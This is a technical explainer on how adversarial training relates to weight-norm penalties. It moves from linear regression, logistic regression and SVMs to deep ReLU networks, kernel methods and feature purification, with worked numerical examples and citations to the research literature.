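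In linear classification, the attacker shifts every example in a class the same way, whereas in regression the direction depends on the sign of each prediction's error. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker adds $-y\varepsilon$ times the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and this attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\varepsilon=0.25$.

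### A penalty that fades

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for logistic regression and compared it with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The $\ell_1$ penalty adds the norm to the loss, whereas adversarial training subtracts it from the margin, inside the loss. The logistic loss is nearly flat where the margin is large, so subtracting a little from the margin there barely changes the loss. The adversarial penalty can therefore shrink toward zero as the model becomes confident.

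The derivative shows how quickly the penalty fades. With the margins held fixed, the average logistic loss increases with the norm at a rate of $\varepsilon$ times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong class on attacked inputs. An untrained model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.5, so the rate is $0.5\varepsilon$. Once the model gives the right class a probability of 0.99 even under attack, the rate is $0.01\varepsilon$. For a lasso penalty, the rate stays constant throughout training. The adversarial penalty doesn't always fade, because a model that can't fit its training data never becomes confident, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training then only worsens the fit.

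This difference may help to explain their MNIST comparison. An $\ell_1$ coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong for the network to fit its training data, yet adversarial training of the same type of network worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$, which is a hundred times larger. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because $\varepsilon$ multiplies the norm inside the loss, while the $\ell_1$ coefficient multiplies a norm that is added to the loss. In logistic regression, a radius of 0.25 shrinks the norm as strongly as a fixed coefficient of 0.0025 once the average probability of the wrong answer under attack falls to 1%.

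The calculation is only suggestive for MNIST, since these networks were deep and the penalty covered a single layer. The comparison is evidence that the $\ell_1$ penalty was the worse regulariser, but it includes no error rates under attack for the penalised networks, so it doesn't test whether smaller weights would have made the network robust.

### Support vector machines

Against a different attacker, the penalty doesn't fade. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of its weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this is equivalent to training with no penalty against an attacker who has one budget $c$ to divide among all the training examples:

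$$\max_{\sum_i\|\Delta x_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i w^\top(x_i+\Delta x_i)\big)=\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i w^\top x_i\big)+c\,\|w\|_* .$$

The equality requires that the data are not separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training example right. Any choice of weights therefore leaves some example with a margin of zero or less. If the attacker uses the whole budget on that example, its margin falls by $c\|w\|_*$ and its hinge loss rises by the same amount. No other allocation of the budget can add more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

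If the data are separable, every margin may be well above 1. The attacker must then use some or all of the budget on perturbations that do not raise the loss, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. This exception is common. Xu and colleagues point out that the Gaussian kernel, a standard way to give support vector machines curved boundaries, always makes the training data separable.

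The shared budget is just as important. In adversarial training each example has its own budget, and the hinge loss on example $i$ becomes $\max(0,\,1-y_iw^\top x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$. Each example whose margin under attack is below 1 adds a penalty of $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and the others add nothing. As training raises more of these margins to 1, the penalty shrinks again, this time in steps.

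### Scale and direction

A classifier withstands every attack on an example if its margin there is greater than $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, or equivalently if

$$\frac{y\,w^\top x}{\|w\|_*}>\varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the normalised margin, which equals the distance from the example to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, also equates the robust radius of a linear classifier with a normalised margin.

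This is the rescaling problem again. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes the numerator and denominator of this fraction by the same factor, so shrinkage alone does not make a linear classifier more robust. The same holds with an intercept if it is multiplied by the same constant. The classifier can become more robust only if the direction of $w$ changes, meaning that the weights change relative to one another.

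Suppose one feature equals the label $y$, and 100 weaker features each equal $0.1y$. Either the strong feature or the weak ones are enough to classify every clean input correctly. Compare a classifier that gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and ignores the rest with one that gives each weak feature a weight of 1 and ignores the strong one:

| | Strong feature only | 100 weak features only |
|---|---|---|
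| Margin | 1 | 10 |
| $\ell_1$ norm of the weights | 1 | 100 |
| Margin divided by $\ell_1$ norm | 1 | 0.1 |
| Margin under $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Margin divided by $\ell_2$ norm | 1 | 1 |

The second classifier has ten times the margin, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 brings all its scores to zero, and any larger attack reverses every answer. Dividing its weights by 100 gives it the same $\ell_1$ norm as the first classifier but shrinks its margin by the same factor, to 0.1, so the same attack still brings its scores to zero. But the two classifiers are equally robust to $\ell_2$ attacks.

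Penalties can still help, because they affect the direction of the learned weights. The loss falls as the margin grows, so adding a penalty on the norm favours weights with a large margin relative to their norm. In this example, an $\ell_1$ penalty leads to a classifier that uses only the strong feature and withstands any $\ell_\infty$ attack smaller than 1. Weight decay instead gives each feature a weight proportional to its strength, such as 1 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. That classifier has a margin of 2 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 11, so it withstands $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to about 0.18. Stronger weight decay shrinks all these weights by the same factor, so this limit does not change.

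### Training on separable data

When the data are separable, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. An attacker can exploit large weights, and *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that whether this stops their growth depends on the attack radius.

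They use the loss $e^{-m}$, which is close to the logistic loss at large margins. For this loss, every attacked example's loss is its clean loss times $e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_*}$, so

$$\log L^{\mathrm{adv}}(w)=\log L(w)+\varepsilon\|w\|_* ,$$

where $L$ is the average loss without an attacker. Let $\gamma$ be the largest normalised margin that any classifier can achieve on all the training examples at once. Enlarging the weights of that best classifier lowers $\log L$ by about $\gamma$ for each unit of norm, while the attacker adds $\varepsilon$.

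If $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\gamma$, large weights raise the training loss more than they lower it. Li and colleagues prove that training then has a single finite solution, which also solves an ordinary training problem with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_*$. By the formula above, $\lambda$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the average clean loss at the solution, so, as in linear regression, it depends on the data and can't be set in advance.

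If $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma$, a classifier can get every training example right under attack. Making its weights larger then always lowers the loss, so adversarial training increases the norm without limit. The simplest version of the norm-shrinkage explanation predicts the opposite. This growth is also faster than in standard training. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the norm that grows roughly like $\log t/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$ after $t$ steps, and in a test with four training points and $\varepsilon=0.95\gamma$, the norm grew much faster with the attacker than without.

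With the size of the weights diverging, only their direction can settle. Without an attacker, gradient descent gradually approaches the direction with the largest $\ell_2$-normalised margin. Training against an $\ell_2$ attacker approaches the same direction, since no other is more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks. For other attackers, Li and colleagues prove that the direction approaches the solution of

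$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i w^\top x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The dual norm comes from the attacker and the $\ell_2$ norm from gradient descent. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma$, the solution approaches the direction most robust to the attacker.

In the example with one strong and 100 weak features, the solution to this problem for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker gives each feature a weight proportional to how far its strength exceeds $\varepsilon$. Features with strength at or below $\varepsilon$ get zero weight.

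| Radius in training | Weight on strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Largest $\ell_\infty$ attack withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The table shows only the relative sizes of the weights. At a radius of 0.1, gradient descent starting from zero gives each weak feature a small weight in its first step. After that, the attack exactly cancels the weak features, so their weights stay constant. They lose influence only because the strong feature's weight grows without limit.

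### How long the direction takes to settle

In other cases, adversarial training usefully shrinks weights. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) studies a single example with $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$, where training starts from the weights $(0,c)$. The second feature is always zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes its weight. The first weight must outgrow it, but grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With a step size of 1, reaching an $\ell_2$-normalised margin of 0.9 takes about 30,000 steps when $c=5$ and nearly a billion when $c=10$.

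With an $\ell_2$ attacker, the useless weight increases the training loss. Starting from the same weights with $c=5$, training against an attacker of radius 0.9 takes the weights to about $(2.9, 1.3)$ in seven steps, with a normalised margin of 0.92. The overall norm falls from 5 to 3.2, but the useful weight grows from zero. Charles and colleagues prove more generally that gradient descent against an $\ell_2$ attacker of radius $\varepsilon < \gamma$ reaches a normalised margin of at least $\varepsilon$, and that the number of steps needed grows at most polynomially in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. Ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many steps.

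This result depends on the gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also consider a procedure that, in each round, adds the new attacked examples to the training data and picks any classifier that fits all the data collected so far. In the worst case, this procedure needs exponentially many rounds in the number of features.

Convergence can be slow under an $\ell_\infty$ attack even with gradient steps. Feng and Paudice (2026) prove in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that adversarial logistic regression approaches the direction found by Li and colleagues at any constant step size, whereas the earlier proof required extremely small steps. They also show that, on one data set with two examples, the distance from the final direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.15 after a billion. The loss may also rise infinitely many times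 during training. The theorems therefore describe the limit of training, and a model trained for a realistic time may still be some distance from it.

The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the attacker. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study steepest descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent but can measure step size in other norms. With very small steps measured in an $\ell_r$ norm, adversarial training approaches the direction of the classifier with the smallest $\ell_r$ norm among those with a margin of at least 1 on every attacked training example. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step, corresponds to the $\ell_1$ norm. In the example above, it would update only the strong feature's weight, so even without an attacker it would find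 the classifier that withstands $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size up to 1.

### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

Developers can also add an explicit penalty to the adversarial loss. Since an $\ell_\infty$ attacker exploits the $\ell_1$ norm, an $\ell_1$ penalty seems the natural choice against one. Tsilivis and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error under attack, which suggest that the best choice also depends on the data:

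- If only a few features determine the label but most entries of each input are nonzero, $\ell_1$ should do better than $\ell_2$ at every radius.
- If most features matter but each input has only a few nonzero entries, $\ell_2$ should do better, even under $\ell_\infty$ attack.
- If few features matter and the inputs have few nonzero entries, the two should be similar without an attacker, and $\ell_1$ should pull ahead as the radius grows.

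Upper bounds can be loose, so they can't settle which penalty gives the lower error. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) calculates the errors exactly for a more restricted case. The inputs have independent Gaussian features, a linear rule, possibly with noise, produces the labels, and the numbers of examples and features go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The errors depend on the weights only through the angle between the learned and true weights and the ratio of the dual norm to the $\ell_2$ norm. Multiplying all the learned weights by a positive constant changes neither, so here too only their direction matters.

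Vilucchio and colleagues split the error under attack into mistakes on clean inputs and correct answers that an attack can reverse. They compared $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ penalties, each with its best coefficient, against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon=0.2$. When there were few examples relative to features, $\ell_1$ gave the lowest error under attack because it left fewer reversible answers. As the data became scarcer, the share of these answers approached zero under the $\ell_1$ penalty but not under the other two.

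They then fixed the ratio at one example per feature and varied the exponent $r$ in the penalty $\sum_j|w_j|^r$. With small radii, the best exponent was close to 2, which is ordinary weight decay. As the radius grew, the best exponent moved smoothly towards 1, and at intermediate radii an exponent between 1 and 2 did better than either. Weight decay is therefore a good choice against weak $\ell_\infty$ attacks but becomes a poorer one as the attacks get stronger. All these models were also trained adversarially, so the comparison does not show how well weight decay would work in place of adversarial training.

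### When alternating training does not converge

In all the convergence results above, the attacker computes new perturbations after every gradient step. For a linear classifier, this amounts to gradient descent on the worst-case loss. If the model instead trains to completion on each set of attacked examples before the attacker responds, the process may never converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear support vector machine.

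The problem comes from features whose average strength is smaller than the radius. The earlier example with strong and weak features shows this for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius 0.2 and a support vector machine with weight decay. Training on clean data gives all the features positive weights, so the attacker lowers the strong feature from $y$ to $0.8y$ and the weak ones from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. The weak features then point to the wrong class, and retraining gives them negative weights, with the strong feature's weight and each weak one's in the proportion 0.8 to $-0.1$. The new classifier gets every clean input wrong because the 100 weak features together outweigh the strong one.

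The attacker now does best by raising the weak features to $0.3y$. Retraining makes their weights positive again, in the proportion 0.8 to 0.3. The resulting classifier gets every clean input right and every attacked input wrong, and the cycle repeats. Each classifier minimises the penalised loss on the attacked data it was trained on, but neither is robust.

Yet a robust solution exists. Balcan and colleagues treat the process as a game between attacker and model, and prove that it has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every feature whose average strength is no larger than the radius. In equilibrium, the attacker moves these features only as far as zero, where they carry no information about the label. Minimising the closed-form worst-case loss also gives them zero weight, because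 the formula accounts for how the attack changes with the weights.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with about 2,000 features, one of which matched the label 70% of the time. The others had an average strength of 0.01, and the attack radius was 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier that labelled every clean input correctly but none under attack. Minimising the closed-form loss gave 70% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs, as the data's construction implies.

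They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using an attack radius of about a quarter of the brightness range and five gradient steps between attacks. After ten rounds, classifiers trained with the closed-form loss robustly classified about 80% of the test images, compared with about 20% for alternating training. With only one gradient step between attacks, the two methods performed similarly. Adding a second step between attacks lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points.

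## Mathematics for deep networks

In a linear model, a change $\Delta x$ to the input moves the output by $w^\top\Delta x$ whatever the input is, so every proof so far could replace the worst-case attack with a term in the dual norm of the weights. In a deep network, the effect of a change depends on the input, so the worst change differs from example to example and has no general formula. Theorists have therefore worked with approximations and special cases. These lead to penalties on the network's sensitivity to input changes near its training data, and that sensitivity can be small even when the weights are large.

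### The input gradient in place of the weights

Over a small enough distance, any smooth loss is nearly a straight line:

$$L(x+\Delta x)\approx L(x)+\nabla_xL(x)^\top\Delta x .$$

The input gradient $\nabla_xL$ now plays the part that the weights played in the linear proofs. By the definition of the dual norm, a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the second term to $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_*$ and no further, so

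$$\max_{\|\Delta x\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\Delta x)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_* .$$

The attacker reaches this value with the same moves as against a linear model, guided by the gradient instead of the weights.

In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the weight vector. Penalising the gradient of the loss is therefore the same as penalising the weights, apart from a factor that comes from the loss. With squared error, the loss on an example with error $e$ has input gradient $-2e\beta$, so the approximation gives a penalty of $2\varepsilon|e|\|\beta\|_*$. This is the middle term of the exact adversarial loss for regression, so the approximation omits only $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. With logistic loss, the factor is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class, as it was for linear classifiers.

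In a network of ReLU units the gradient also depends on which units are active. For any given input, each unit either passes its signal on or blocks it. Leaving out the bias terms, which shift the output but do not affect its slope, the network treats nearby inputs as a linear model with the matrix

$$J(x)=W_L\,\Phi_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots\Phi_1(x)\,W_1 .$$

Here $W_1,\dots,W_L$ are the layers' weight matrices, and each $\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every blocked one. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is constant within a cell of inputs that share the same pattern of active units, and it can change abruptly at the edge of the cell. Because sensitivity varies between cells even though the weights are the same, training can lower the gradient at the training examples by switching units off there, or by making layers cancel each other, without shrinking any weights.

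### Where the approximation fails

The approximation gets worse as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows and as the loss curves more sharply. If the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance, the estimate of the worst-case loss for an $\ell_2$ attacker is off by at most $H\varepsilon^2/2$, so doubling the radius quadruples the possible error. The gradient jumps at the edge of a ReLU cell, so no finite $H$ exists there.

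The first-order approximation can fail badly even for a network with one input. Let the score for the correct class be $f(x)=1-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.1)$, so that the prediction is right as long as $f$ is positive. At $x=0$ the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is zero. The gradient penalty is therefore also zero, and under the approximation no attack can do any harm. But the score falls to zero at $x=0.2$, and any larger $x$ reverses the prediction. A gradient penalty does not discourage a network from surrounding its training examples with small flat regions like this one.

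Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues use, recomputes the gradient after every step. If it also starts from a random point within the radius, it has a good chance of landing where the loss is sloped and following the gradient to a higher loss. Training against such an attack therefore penalises increases in loss that can't be predicted from the gradient at the original input, so the penalty $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_*$ no longer describes the effect of training.

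### A penalty on the Jacobian

One theorem deals with iterative attacks directly. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, consider an attacker who tries to move the network's logits (its raw scores for the classes) as far as possible from where they were. Training minimises the ordinary loss on clean inputs plus $\lambda$ times that distance:

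$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(y,f(x))+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)\|_q\Big].$$

If every permitted change keeps the input inside its cell, then $f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)$ is exactly $J(x)\Delta x$. The largest distance is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the operator norm of the Jacobian,

$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)v\|_q ,$$

which is the most that the network can amplify a small change. When $p$ and $q$ are both 2, this is the largest singular value of $J(x)$, also known as its spectral norm. For a linear model with one output, it is the dual norm of the weights. The theorem is thus a real generalisation of the linear result, but the quantity it penalises belongs to the network and the example together. Roth and colleagues call it data-dependent for this reason.

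They also prove that the two training methods take the same steps. The standard way to find a largest singular value is the power method, which repeatedly sends a direction forwards through the matrix and back through its transpose. With $p$ and $q$ each equal to 1, 2 or $\infty$, projected gradient steps on the input reproduce a version of the power method exactly, provided that

- the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are;
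- the whole ball of permitted changes lies inside one cell;
- the attacker maximises the distance between logits;
- the attack's step size goes to infinity, so that each step forgets the one before.

The condition on step size matters only for matching the algorithms, since the two objectives are equal without it. The other conditions are more restrictive. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues define it maximises the classification loss, not the distance between logits. Roth and colleagues show that attacks on the classification loss also consist of forward and backward passes, but the loss determines the direction in which the logits are pushed, which need not be the direction the network amplifies most. The cell condition is also hard to guarantee at the radii people use in practice. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately as long as the Jacobian stays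 nearly constant within the radius, and they support this with experiments on image classifiers. They leave open a proof that allows for crossing cell boundaries, which they describe as highly nontrivial.

For some pairs of norms, the two equivalent procedures may both fail to find the maximum. Computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker when the distance between logits is measured in the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ norm, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

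The power method suggests another reason why gradient penalties can fail against iterative attacks. Suppose a Jacobian multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 1, and the loss gradient initially points mostly along the weaker direction, with components in the ratio 0.1 to 1.

| Backward passes | Direction of the attack | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 1) | 1.29 |
| 2 | (2.7, 1) | 2.83 |
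| 3 | (24.3, 1) | 3.00 |

A gradient penalty uses one backward pass, so it would capture less than half of the sensitivity that an iterative attack finds. This argument is strongest when the attack targets the distance between logits. For the classification loss and a very small radius, a single nonzero gradient already gives the best attack, and further passes help only because the loss is curved within the radius.

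### An exact formula for kernel methods

There is a family of nonlinear models for which the attacker does disappear from the loss, if the attack takes place in the right space. Kernel methods turn each input into a long, possibly infinite, list of features $\phi(x)$, chosen in advance, and fit a linear model to those features. The norm $\|f\|$ of the fitted function is the length of its weight vector in the feature space. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker add a vector $d$ of length at most $\delta$ to the features, and the linear proof carries over:

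$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2 .$$

A real attacker changes the input, not the features. For that attacker the formula is only an upper bound, because many movements in feature space correspond to no input. The bound holds for every change to the input that moves the features by at most $\delta$.

The gap between feature attacks and input attacks can be wide. The Gaussian kernel gives every input a feature vector of length 1. Let the fitted function be $f=\phi(x_0)$ for some input $x_0$, so that its norm and its value at $x_0$ are both 1. With $\delta=0.1$, an attacker who works on features can shorten the vector and bring the output down to 0.9. An attacker who works on inputs can only reach other vectors of length 1, and within the same distance the output falls no lower than $1-\delta^2/2=0.995$. The formula therefore overstates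 the harm at $x_0$ twentyfold. It still gives a guarantee, since a model that withstands the feature attack also withstands the corresponding input attack, but $\|f\|$ may be a poor measure of how vulnerable the model is.

The formula also shows more precisely how adversarial training relates to ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the loss by solving a sequence of ridge problems, each with its own penalty and a weight for each training example. Working out their update for nonzero errors $e_i$ gives

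$$w_i=1+\frac{\delta\|f\|}{|e_i|},\qquad \lambda=\delta^2+\frac{\delta}{\|f\|}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|e_i| .$$

Examples that the model already fits closely get the largest weights, so adversarial training can keep a perfect fit that ordinary ridge regression would give up. In the earlier case with one weight and answers of 1 and 3, a radius of 0.5 gave a weight of 1.2. The corresponding ridge problem counts the first example three times as heavily as the second.

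Deep networks, unlike kernel methods, learn their features. For a network's last layer, the formula still correctly relates the layer's norm to the harm from perturbing its inputs. But how far an attacker can move those inputs depends on all the earlier layers, which training also changes.

### Why layer norms are a poor measure of sensitivity

Researchers who want a number for a whole network often use the norms of its layers. Blocking a signal never makes it larger, so the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices:

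$$\|J(x)\|_2\le\|W_L\|_2\,\|W_{L-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2 .$$

Layers with small norms therefore guarantee low sensitivity, and also robustness if the margins are large enough. It does not follow that robust networks have layers with small norms, but the norm-shrinkage explanation requires something closer to this converse.

The simplest obstacle is a symmetry. For any positive $c$, a ReLU unit satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying the weights and biases going into a hidden layer by 1,000 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 1,000 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. In a chain of two units with weights of 1 and 1, this changes the weights to 1,000 and 0.001 and raises the sum of their squares from 2 to about a million. The rescaling in earlier sections multiplied every score by the same factor, but this one leaves the scores unchanged, so dividing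 the total norm by the margin doesn't remove the problem.

Training limits this freedom somewhat. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews a proof that, under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers stays constant. A network that starts with small weights therefore keeps its layers roughly balanced. Weight decay also favours balance, because balanced layers have the smallest sum of squared weights for a given function. Comparing the norms of two networks trained in the same way therefore has some meaning, but the result depends on the starting weights and the training method as well as on the function.

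This kind of rescaling does not change the product of the layer norms, but the product can still far exceed the network's Lipschitz constant. (The global Lipschitz constant is the steepest change in the output anywhere, and a local one covers only the inputs near a given point.) Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that every layer of a ReLU network can have an arbitrarily large norm while the network's Lipschitz constant is zero. Their construction uses diagonal weight matrices. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000 and deletes the second, and the next layer deletes the first and multiplies the second by 1,000, the input has no effect on the output.

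That network gives the same output for every input, so it can't classify anything, but the same construction can be part of a useful network. If we add a third coordinate that both layers multiply by 1, the network passes that coordinate through unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product of its layer norms is still a million. The Lipschitz constant depends on whether the next layer uses the directions that one layer amplifies.

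Even the true global Lipschitz constant can be a poor measure of robustness. Liang and Huang assume that examples from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so no input is within $\varepsilon$ of examples from two classes. They prove that a network can then classify every example correctly under attack and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. The proof adds two regions far from any data and requires the network's output to differ between them by at least 1. Moving the regions closer together makes the slope between them as steep as desired, but no attack on a real example can reach that slope.

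These are existence proofs and do not show that training finds such networks. Roth and colleagues give a more natural case, a classifier whose output is constant around each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant is huge, yet it is about as robust as a classifier can be. Forcing the global constant down can also prevent a good fit. Liang and Huang give the example of $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches a magnitude of 4, so no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit it well.

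### Smaller norms can mean less robustness

The best remaining version of the norm-shrinkage explanation uses the ratio between the norm of all the parameters and the margin. A theory of this ratio exists for deep networks, but it describes ordinary training, with no attacker.

The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. As Vardi explains, once gradient descent with infinitesimal steps has fitted the training data well enough under logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit and their direction settles. It settles on a stationary point of the problem

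$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example.}$$

A stationary point here (a KKT point) satisfies the first-order conditions for having the smallest parameter norm with a margin of 1, though its norm may not be the smallest. Ordinary training thus already favours a small norm relative to the margin, which makes a linear classifier robust to $\ell_2$ attacks.

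In a network with one hidden layer, it can do the opposite. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study nearly perpendicular inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. They construct a ReLU network that classifies every training example correctly and withstands attacks of a size proportional to $\sqrt d$. They then prove that every stationary point of the problem above is vulnerable to much smaller attacks. This holds for any number of hidden units and any starting point from which training fits the data.

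For example, suppose there are 2,500 perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100, with half in each class. One network has a separate hidden unit for each input, with a bias that keeps the unit off for all other inputs. Another has only two hidden units, each of which adds up the evidence for one class.

| | One unit per example | One unit per class |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on every example | 1 | 1 |
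| Sum of squared parameters | about 5,000 | about 1.4 |
| Length of attack that reverses predictions | at least 50 | just over 2 |

The network with the much smaller norm is also the fragile one. It keeps its norm small by sharing a unit among 1,250 examples, and an attacker can exploit this by moving the input a tiny distance away from all of those examples at once. In the first network, such an attack barely affects any unit because the biases filter out weak signals.

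In the theorem, the attack is a multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, the sum of the training inputs with their labels as signs. Vardi and colleagues point out that this vector, added or subtracted according to the class, works on every training example. It also works on every network of this type that gradient descent might reach from the same data. This fits the well-known observations that, in real networks, a single perturbation can fool a classifier on many images and attacks on one network often work on another.

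The theorem requires fewer training examples than dimensions, and fewer still if the inputs overlap. An extension allows any number of examples as long as few have exactly the minimum margin. In experiments, the same perturbation reversed almost all predictions on data sets much larger than the theorem allows. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) describes a related result by Frei and colleagues (2023) for data that form many clusters with little correlation between them. In that result, a two-layer ReLU network trained on such data generalises well but isn't robust to small attacks, although a much more robust two-layer network exists.

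The norm that training favours also depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory from gradient descent to all steepest-descent methods. Each method approaches a stationary point of the same problem, except that the problem uses the norm in which the method measures its steps instead of the $\ell_2$ norm. The answer is less settled for Adam, which developers often use for language models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis that found a preference for a large margin relative to the $\ell_2$ norm, and later analyses that found the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead. It also cites 2025 work in which the result depends on how training divides the data into batches. A single norm therefore seems unlikely to explain the behaviour of all trained networks, even without an attacker.

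### What the attacker adds

Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extend this theory to adversarial training. They begin with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU units and so compute a linear function. On linearly separable data, adversarial training makes the product of the weight matrices converge to the direction with the largest margin on the original examples. Ordinary training of fully connected linear networks converges to the same direction, as $\ell_2$-adversarial and ordinary training did for linear classifiers.

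For nonlinear homogeneous networks, Lyu and Zhu find that adversarial training favours a large margin on the adversarial examples. They take this as support for the old conjecture that adversarial training works by moving the decision boundary. In the minimisation problem, the norm is unchanged, but the constraints now apply to attacked inputs.

This weakens the case for predicting that adversarial training shrinks weights. A network with a margin of at least 1 on every permitted version of an example also has a margin of at least 1 on the example itself. Defending against attacks can therefore rule out solutions but not add any, so the minimum norm either stays the same or rises. In the example with 2,500 inputs, any radius above 2 rules out the network with one unit per class. Training is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, which may not be the true minimum, so a particular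 run could still end with a smaller norm, although the theory gives no reason to expect it.

### Feature purification

In the most detailed rival account, *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) conclude that adversarial training cleans up the features that individual hidden units detect.

In their model, each input is a combination of about $k$ patterns from a dictionary of $d$ perpendicular patterns, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and may also contain noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learns to classify these inputs by gradient descent.

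After ordinary training, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and at least a constant fraction of $d$ hidden units each detect mainly one pattern. But every gradient step also pushes each unit slightly towards the average direction that separates the classes. That direction contains all $d$ patterns, so the unit gains a tiny weight on every pattern in the dictionary, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

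The mixture is harmless on clean inputs but not under attack. For example, suppose there are 10,000 patterns, of which 28 appear in a given input with strengths of plus or minus 0.19, so that the input has length 1. Each unit has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.003 on each of the others. On a clean input, the mixture changes a unit's signal by only about 0.003, because few patterns are present and their signs partly cancel. An attack of length 0.2, spread evenly over the dictionary, changes each pattern by just 0.002, but the 10,000 changes add up to shift every unit by 0.06. The total shift across the 28 active units is about 1.7, which reverses the prediction because the score on a clean input is typically no larger than about 1. Without the mixture, the total shift would be about 0.06.

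Adversarial training removes the mixtures and hardly changes the main feature of each unit. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that further training on attacked examples, even with a simple one-step attack, makes the network almost perfectly robust to every perturbation of the same size. In the numerical example, removing the mixture would lower the $\ell_2$ norm of a unit's weights by about 4% but cut the effect of the attack by a factor of about 30.

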